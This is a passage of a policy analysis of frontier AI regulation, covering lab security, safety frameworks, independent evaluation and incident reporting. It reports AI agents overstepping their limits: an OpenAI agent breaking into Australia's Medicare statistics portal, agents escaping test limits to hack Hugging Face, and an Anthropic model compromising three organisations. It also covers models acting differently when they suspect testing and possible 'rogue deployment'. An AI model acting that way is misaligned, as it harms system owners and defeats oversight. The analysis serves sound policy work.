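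A developer also has to protect the systems where staff train, change and test models. An intruder there might do more damage by altering the training data than by stealing the weights, because the developer could then release a model with a hidden flaw to millions of users. Sensible controls include requiring a second person to approve changes to training code, and keeping a tamper-proof record of the data and code used to build each model.

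The model itself may misuse the environment too. Developers now let models write code, run experiments and browse websites, often with access similar to an employee's. A model doing this work should have access only to the files and sites it needs, and it shouldn't be able to edit the logs of its activity. In the Medicare case, a rule limiting the model to the portal's public pages, enforced outside the model, might have prevented the breach. Encrypting the weights would have made no difference, because nobody stole them.

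### Anthropic's threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it told them that it had met the threshold, and that it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

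A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this and the statement in the prospectus can both be true, because the system card assesses a single model, while the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go.

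Outsiders could notice this difference only because Anthropic had published the threshold in advance. They could see that the company had passed a point it had itself described as serious, and could ask what it would do next. Without the published threshold, a statement that AI was speeding up the company's research would have looked like an ordinary boast to investors. Outsiders could also check which rules applied, because Anthropic keeps old versions of the policy online, with marked-up changes for recent ones. Version 3.4 had been in force since 8 July.

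Outsiders could not use the published threshold to check whether the decision was right. If a research project took six months with AI and would have taken twelve without it, AI doubled the pace. If it would have taken ten, the speed-up was only about 1.7 times and the company is below the threshold. Nobody can observe the same company doing the same project without AI, so the answer depends on an estimate that outsiders have little means of testing.

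A decision based on a forecast is even harder to check, but using forecasts is probably still the better policy because precautions take time to prepare. A company that waits for proof may pass the threshold before its precautions are ready.

The new state laws probably did little to bring about the disclosure. Faster research isn't in itself a catastrophic risk under those laws, and in California any related assessment of internal use would go to the state confidentially. The public learned of the decision from a document for investors, which the company had to file only because it was selling shares to the public.

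It is also unclear whether a state could penalise Anthropic for breaking the policy. Anthropic calls it "a voluntary framework", and a company can keep a voluntary policy alongside the framework it publishes to comply with the law. The penalties apply only to the framework required by law, so anyone relying on a safety promise should check which document contains it.

### Can companies write their own rules?

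The main objection to safety frameworks is that a company can satisfy the law by promising very little. None of the three states sets a minimum standard for a threshold, so a developer could choose one so high that no model will ever reach it and still comply.

Penalties for breaking a framework could make frameworks worse by encouraging vague commitments. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside experts have spent 30 days trying and failing to defeat its safeguards, and another promises to "consider appropriate testing". Only the first promise is specific enough for an attorney general to easily prove a breach, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

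Companies can also withdraw promises that become inconvenient. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. The post says this commitment had been removed by version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports.

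California's law would not prevent a company from weakening its safety framework, even one the law requires. The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making the change, so it could release a model under the weaker framework and tell the public three weeks later.

Supporters of the state laws reply that detailed rules would quickly go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and argues that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Brookings similarly sees disclosure as a way to produce information that later policy will need. Anthropic went through five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, which supports the point about speed because no legislature could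 revise a statute that often.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Published documents also let readers compare companies. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched leading companies' public documents for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft of the EU's code. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the draft measures weren't outlandish, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers recorded what companies had written and didn't test whether the companies did it or whether it complied with the law.

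The supporters are right that a legislature shouldn't try to write the tests itself. But publishing a promise makes it enforceable only if it is specific, and the state laws do little to make companies be specific. It would help if the laws required each company to choose a measurable threshold for each catastrophic risk, and to publish any weakening of its framework 30 days before it takes effect. Neither change would require legislators to predict what next year's models can do.

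### How Australia's duties would fit

Australia's planned duties on security, risk management and publication overlap heavily with these laws. A large developer that already publishes a framework for California could probably use most of it in Australia.

Developers might have to widen their risk assessments. The government wants companies to manage "serious" risks, which seems broader than the American definition of catastrophe. After the Medicare breach, the duty would probably cover intrusions into government systems even if they cost less than a billion dollars. Developers would then need lower thresholds, and would have to test whether ordinary models overstep their instructions as well as whether a model could help build a weapon.

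The security duty also seems closer to the EU's approach than the American one, because it would apply throughout development and deployment. A company would probably have to do more than describe how it protects its weights. The regulator might reasonably expect controls on what a model can access while it runs, since that was the weakness in the Medicare case.

The bill will need to specify whether breaking a published framework is itself a breach of the law, and whether the regulator can read the redacted parts. If breaking a framework is not a breach, the duty to publish would be much weaker than California's. Giving the regulator access to the redacted parts would add little burden, because California already requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years.

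## Independent evaluation and government access to models

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so someone outside the company needs to check them. People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for three different jobs: testing a model, auditing a company's procedures and verifying its safety claims. A law that requires one of these may not require the others.

### Testing, auditing and verifying

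Government institutes, non-profits and specialist firms test what a model can do and how it behaves, usually in the weeks before its release. They need to use the model itself, preferably including a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. If the testers find that the model can break into a well-defended network, the developer can add safeguards, limit who gets access or delay the launch, though where testing is voluntary it can also launch without doing any of these.

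An audit checks whether the company did what its procedures require. The auditor needs records, logs and interviews, but might never use a model. Audits usually look back over a fixed period, as the yearly audits in Illinois will. A bad result in Illinois would be evidence that the company broke its own framework, which can lead to a civil penalty.

Audits can catch failures that no test of a model would reveal. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for about 11 months in the company's exchanges with contractors. Someone testing a version with the filters on would not have noticed the problem, but an auditor who checked the company's logs against a list of where the filters should have been running probably would have.

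Verifying a safety claim, such as "this model can't replace our researchers", means deciding whether the evidence supports it. The verifier needs the data behind the claim, including results the company chose not to publish. Verification is most useful before the company relies on the claim to release a model.

An unfavourable evaluation often shows that a claim is unsupported rather than false. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. The sensible response would be for the company to supply better evidence or withdraw the claim, but METR could not make Anthropic do either.

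### Who can insist on seeing a model

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release but can't compel a company to hand one over. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, despite an agreement at an international summit in November 2023 (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has since found dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before release. But in September 2026 the White House asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, a delay that could easily take up all the time available for testing before a launch.

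Companies that sign the EU's code of practice normally have to let qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act if a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and it can fine a company that refuses. This is a much stronger position than the UK's. However, the Act mainly concerns models on the market, so the power will probably be most useful after release.

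China checks many generative AI services before the public can use them. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots, and in practice the filing works much like a licence.

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements in 2024 with unusually exact pass marks. Reviewers put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The company can do this testing itself or hire someone else to do it.

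A numerical pass mark is easy to enforce, but these tests mostly check what a chatbot says, including whether it violates official political values. They would reveal little about whether a model could break into a government portal. The measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China.

Australia plans to require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation. In October, a parliamentary inquiry suggested two ways of doing this, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The government would place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and security agencies would get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

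That condition would miss any model trained overseas, even if Australians used it widely. A condition on supplying a model in Australia would cover far more models. Australia's AI Safety Institute could do some of the testing. However, the launch announcement by Ayres and Charlton describes technical assessments and research but doesn't mention a power to demand access to a model.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Can they insist on access? | When | After a bad result |
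|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers | No | Mostly before release | The developer decides |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | Only if the company has signed | Mostly before release | The company must reconsider whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Office | Officials or experts they appoint | Yes | Mostly after release | The Commission can demand changes or a recall |
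| China | The company or a firm it hires, then the authorities | Yes | Before public release | The company has to fix the service before launch |
| Illinois | Auditor that the company hires | Yes, from 2028 | Every year | Possible civil penalty for breaking the framework |
| Australia (planned) | Not settled | Yes, if the bill follows the announcement | Not settled | Not settled |

The US federal government relies on companies' promises for now, although some bills in Congress would require audits. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

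### The House of Commons committee's case for legal powers

On 18 November 2026 a committee of British MPs argued that the UK's voluntary system is no longer enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety:

1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable
2. no statutory power to get access to models
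3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt a deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee had opened its inquiry only on 13 October, when it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and then put their evidence to four large developers (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The report is the first of a series.

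Its case for statutory access is that goodwill doesn't guarantee the UK institute will see a new model before release. The 17-day interruption supports this. A foreign government could interrupt the testing even though the institute had done nothing wrong and the developers may have been willing to cooperate.

A British statute might not have prevented the interruption. The committee points out that American and Chinese firms, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. Under that condition, developers in September would have had to choose between annoying the White House and delaying their British launch. Many might have chosen the delay, which would still be better than launching an untested model. But the condition would do little about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

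Making access mandatory could also damage a relationship between companies and testers that has worked fairly well. A company forced to give access might provide only a login, without the explanations of odd results and the help from engineers that a willing company may offer. The law would therefore need to specify what access includes, such as technical support and enough time to finish the tests.

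The UK institute isn't a regulator. Even with full access, nothing obliges a developer to act when the institute's assessment differs from its own. The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what level of risk is acceptable. This seems right, since the developer bears only part of the harm if its judgement is wrong. But officials can overrule a company sensibly only if independent verification gives them evidence that doesn't come from the company alone.

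### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what that evidence might look like. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly (METR, 2026). The review of the February risk report, described above, was much more critical. The most revealing case, in November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

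In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was below the twofold threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

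METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had understated how close the company was to that threshold.

METR estimated Anthropic's rate of model improvement without running any unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure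 were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI would then account for an increase to about 1.8 times the earlier pace, which is below the threshold. However, AI was probably already helping researchers during the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. People could therefore reasonably disagree, based on the same data, about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. A law that attaches duties to such a threshold should require companies to publish their estimate and its range, not just whether they think they have crossed it.

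The public can check only part of METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it.

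The finding about the August report is fairly strong because readers can compare the public and private wording. They mostly have to trust METR instead of Anthropic for the estimate that progress has doubled. That is an improvement, since METR isn't selling the model, but it is much weaker than evidence another scientist could check.

It is also hard to tell whether the review changed what Anthropic did. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but Zinner shows that the company had already warned investors this might happen.

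Outside evaluation can also produce findings that no single company would be likely to publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report's main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. The American transparency reports don't cover models that only a company's own staff use, so an evaluation like this may be the public's best source of information about those models.

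### When a model suspects a test

A model may detect a test and behave differently from how it would in real use. Laws therefore shouldn't treat good behaviour in a test as proof of safety, and should also require evidence from real use, such as monitoring records.

When a model suspects it is being tested, a good result is much harder to interpret because the model may be behaving better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its assessment.

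### How independent the evaluators are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has.

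Events in 2026 partly address this. METR made its sharpest criticism of Anthropic in November, two months after Gyges wrote. METR took no payment for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have also improved. The company could still veto publication of a review released on 20 October, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Under the newer arrangement, six METR staff have nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

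Gyges's point about authority still stands. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that needs access to do its work depends on whoever grants that access, even if it isn't paid. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, especially if a regulator had to approve any decision to dismiss an evaluator.

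Public bodies have conflicts of interest as well. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, planned to keep that post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Rules on employment and shareholdings should therefore apply to government evaluators too.

### Accreditation and the supply of evaluators

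Accreditation would give companies and regulators a list of evaluators they could trust. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK AI Security Institute help set the requirements and the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. Their proposal is mainly for public procurement, especially for critical infrastructure, but a regulator could use the same list for frontier models.

Nobody has settled how to evaluate frontier models independently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no established methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Official certification could make weak methods look rigorous. Cotra, who works with METR, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find.

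That is a good argument against accrediting particular tests, but a scheme could start with the evaluators' independence, security and record-keeping, which other professions already know how to check. Legislators could also require companies to make claims specific enough to verify, such as "the model failed all 20 of these attacks" rather than "we take cyber risk seriously".

Evaluator capacity may be less of an obstacle than it seems. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Twenty assessments of that size in a year would take about 550 person-weeks, or around 12 people working full-time. The cost would be trivial for companies this large.

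Finding those 12 people is harder, because few people have the skills and AI companies can hire them too. The UK institute has recruited good technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. Australia's newer institute would probably struggle to test every frontier model alone. It could share the work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the UK's free testing software.

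Relying on a few shared evaluators is risky, though, because several governments could easily repeat the same evaluator's mistake. METR, for example, has worked with five large developers, partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

### Keeping secrets and publishing evidence

Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, and attackers do target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a part of its network it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near misses.

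This is a reason to control how evaluators work rather than exclude them. Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware and a place to work, which should make it easier to keep the most sensitive files on Anthropic's systems. Testers also have to contain the model. Onwurah's letter describes how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

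Deciding how much evidence to publish is difficult. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If McCandlish is right, publishing the details might increase the risk METR was studying.

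Cotra replies that outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one unless they see the evidence. Publication also lets companies learn from each other's safety work, which competitors find hard to share privately. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

A law could largely address both concerns by requiring the company to give the regulator the full evidence immediately and the public a redacted version that describes what is missing. It could also require the company to publish the redacted parts after about a year, unless the regulator agrees that publishing them would still be dangerous. Many of the redactions would probably be unnecessary by then, because research secrets lose their value quickly in this industry.

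## Reporting incidents to government

Evaluators miss some dangerous behaviour, and sometimes a model causes harm during testing. Reporting duties are meant to ensure that authorities learn of such failures in time to limit the harm and warn others. In the Medicare case, which shaped Australia's planned duty, OpenAI told the government 84 days after the event.

### The Medicare portal breach

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental agent that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian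 Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files.

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to date the access to about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Albanese has given the date as 18 June. Both are probably right, because it was still 18 June in California. The news then travelled slowly:

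- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. It was reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, following the Hugging Face intrusion in July.
- On 10 September, at 2.42 am, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability".
- On 11 September, at 2.12 pm, the agency's staff found the email in their daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security agency.
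- About 19 September, nine days after the email, the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.
- On 22 September, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).
- On 23 September, Albanese made the breach public.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access. Services Australia confirmed that the agent had written files, but the more reassuring findings seem to rest largely on OpenAI's own review.

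Other systems besides the portal were also involved. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four agencies in late September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have handled its response better. It had waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

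OpenAI also wrote to the wrong address, or at least an unhelpful one, since it was meant for members of the public who had spotted a weakness. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, a page for such reports, directs anyone reporting a cyber-attack to ASD instead. Neither route was designed for a company whose own software had carried out the intrusion.

### The rapid review

The government commissioned a review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) carried it out with ASD, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and other bodies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. In its release, *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents*, the government called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident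 Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure. It also acknowledges that the government's well-tested procedures for malicious attacks weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. Because nobody was sure how new the incident was, its wider implications weren't examined across government in the early days. The review predicts more incidents of this kind.

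Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour departs from what the developer intended. Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including of near misses, perhaps by protecting companies that report. Accepting these recommendations commits ministers only to considering a reporting rule, but they have separately promised one as part of the six planned duties.

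The other recommendations include exchanging staff with AI companies, reducing the number of government systems that anyone can reach from the internet, and training public servants. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans must also report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

### What counts as an incident

A law can define an incident by the harm it causes or by what the model did.

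The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents mostly by the harm they cause. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For an AI system that sorts CVs, the fundamental rights category matters most, because unlawful discrimination against applicants could qualify without any physical injury.

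California's "critical safety incident" is narrower. It covers four things:

- someone gaining access to a frontier model's weights, altering them or stealing them, where this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

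Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt. New York's amended act takes a similar approach.

A test based on harm is easier to apply, since a company usually knows whether somebody died. But it produces few reports about the failures that are most useful to learn from. The Medicare agent took an action on a foreign government's computer that its developer hadn't authorised, and did almost no damage. Recommendation 3 would cover this incident because the recommendation refers to behaviour.

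However, defining incidents by the model's behaviour could require far too many reports. If one run in a million included an attempt to get past an access block, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports. A workable test might be whether the model entered or changed someone else's system without permission. That would include the Medicare portal incident but exclude the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which was a near miss.

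Near misses matter because the same agent might succeed next time. The EU's code of practice calls for data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident. Individual reports on every attempt would overwhelm a regulator, so a quarterly summary with counts by type and a few examples would probably be more useful.

### Incidents during training and internal use

A definition limited to released products would miss most of the incidents that prompted this debate. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, began in a test. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, describes another case that Anthropic reported in July 2026. An Anthropic model compromised the infrastructure of three organisations from a partner's evaluation environment, after a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access. Both cases, like the Medicare breach, happened before any customer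 was involved.

California's act covers internal use, and a company's report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. The EU position is less clear. A recital in the AI Act says a developer should report a serious incident caused by the "development or use" of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but recitals guide courts' interpretation of a law without creating duties themselves. Australia's bill should expressly cover training and internal use, given where Australia's own incident came from.

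### When the clock starts

The reporting period could run from when the incident happens, when the company discovers it or when the company confirms it. Under most laws, it starts at discovery or something close to it, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about.

In the Medicare case, this choice matters more than the number of days. OpenAI took 55 days to find the incident, from 18 June to 12 August, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. A law requiring a report within an hour of discovery could have shortened only the second delay. Such a law might even discourage companies from reviewing old runs, since they would have to report only what they found. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a monitoring duty, at least for agents that can reach the internet. The law could also treat a company as knowing whatever a reasonable check of its logs would have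 revealed.

If the reporting deadline runs from confirmation, investigators have time to rule out false alarms, but they can also investigate for weeks before they have to report. Services Australia took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability after reading OpenAI's email.

### Who is told, and what the reports contain

Incident reports usually go to a public authority where the law applies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services. California's act doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered, unless that organisation is an appropriate authority in an emergency. This is a strange gap for cyber incidents, because the system's owner is the one who can fix the weakness and check what else the intruder did. A good reporting duty would require developers to tell both the authority and the owner, and would give companies a contact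 that somebody monitors around the clock.

OpenAI's wish to finish its investigation first is understandable, and staged reporting would let it send a short report early and add its findings later. The first report needs little more than the date, the system affected, what the company knows so far and a contact. California asks for about this much: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use.

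Under the EU's code of practice, the initial report covers the harm, the people affected, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days after that. Under this arrangement, OpenAI could have sent a two-paragraph warning in August and the detailed account in September.

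Confidentiality affects how candid these reports are. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies. Some delay before publication is also sensible, because attackers could use a report that describes an unfixed weakness. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify, because it keeps other developers from learning about mistakes they could avoid.

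### How the deadlines compare

The deadlines range from 12 hours to 30 days, and they attach to different events and different organisations.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (hiring and credit from 2 December 2027) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | Developer becomes aware of the incident | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
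| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure disruption; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Developer becomes aware of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an appropriate authority such as the police |
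| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer's knowledge of the incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Check the enacted text | Check the enacted text | Check the enacted text | Check the enacted text |
| Australian Privacy Act | Breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspicion, then notice as soon as practicable | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Privacy regulator and people affected |
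| Australian critical infrastructure law | Cyber incident affecting a critical asset | 12 hours for a significant impact on essential services; 72 hours for other relevant impacts | Operator becomes aware | ASD |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI set final deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a developer must report immediately once it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. An employer that uses AI to sort CVs, for example, must tell the developer immediately if it discovers a serious incident, and then tell the authorities.

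New York gives developers a fifth of the time that California does to report nearly the same kind of event. Illinois may not follow either state. In practice, a company covered by several of these laws will have to prepare for the shortest deadline that could apply, because it may not know in the first few hours which category an incident belongs to.

The two Australian laws require the organisation that holds the data or runs the infrastructure to report incidents. This makes sense for ordinary cyber-attacks, because attackers can't be expected to report themselves. But when a company's model breaches another organisation's systems, the company may know about the breach weeks before the victim does.

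### The Medicare timeline under each regime

The date column in the next table shows when a report would have been due if the duty had applied. Deadlines under the two Australian laws run from 11 September, when Services Australia read the email. The other deadlines run from 12 August, the assumed date on which OpenAI discovered the breach. The documents show only that its staff had recorded the incident by then, so the true deadlines could be earlier.

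| Regime | Was a report due? | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | No | 27 August | A national authority in the EU |
| EU code of practice | Unclear, probably not | 17 August | AI Office |
| California | Probably not | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | No, not yet in force | 15 August | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | No, not yet in force | None | None |
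| Australian Privacy Act | Probably not | 11 October to finish the assessment | Privacy regulator and people affected |
| Australian critical infrastructure law | Probably not | 14 September, for the 72-hour duty | ASD |

The EU's high-risk rules clearly didn't apply, because researching medicine spending isn't a listed use, the duties hadn't started and the breach was in Australia.

The code of practice is the hardest to apply. OpenAI has signed it, and the five-day deadline covers cyber-attacks. But an event must still be a serious incident, and it is difficult to call reading some program files and aggregate statistics serious harm to property or anything else on the list. The model was also experimental, and a developer could argue that it had never reached the EU market. A cautious signatory would probably have reported anyway, because an unnecessary report is little trouble compared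 with an argument with the AI Office.

Under California's law, deception is the only remaining ground for reporting, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. The agent got around a government website's access blocks, but that isn't the same as deceiving the developer, and the public accounts don't suggest that it misled OpenAI. The experimental model may also have fallen below the 10^26 threshold, in which case it wouldn't be a frontier model. New York's act would probably have led to the same result had it been in force.

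Australia's Privacy Act applies only to personal information, and the evidence so far is that the agent reached none. Sparke Helmore points out that an organisation must still make a "reasonable and expeditious" assessment when it suspects a breach, so Services Australia had to check. The critical infrastructure law probably didn't apply to a statistics portal. If it had, the agency's report to ASD on 15 September would have been a day late if the deadline ran from when staff read the email, but on time if it ran from when they confirmed the problem.

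OpenAI therefore probably broke no reporting deadline. Even on the strictest reading of the foreign rules, EU and Californian officials would have learned of the breach in August, but the Australian government would have known then only if those officials chose to tell it. This strongly supports an Australian duty to report any incident that affects Australian systems, wherever the model was running. It also supports agreements between regulators to forward reports, which would help countries that have no reporting law.

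Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. With a 72-hour reporting deadline from discovery, the government would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did but still eight weeks after the incident.

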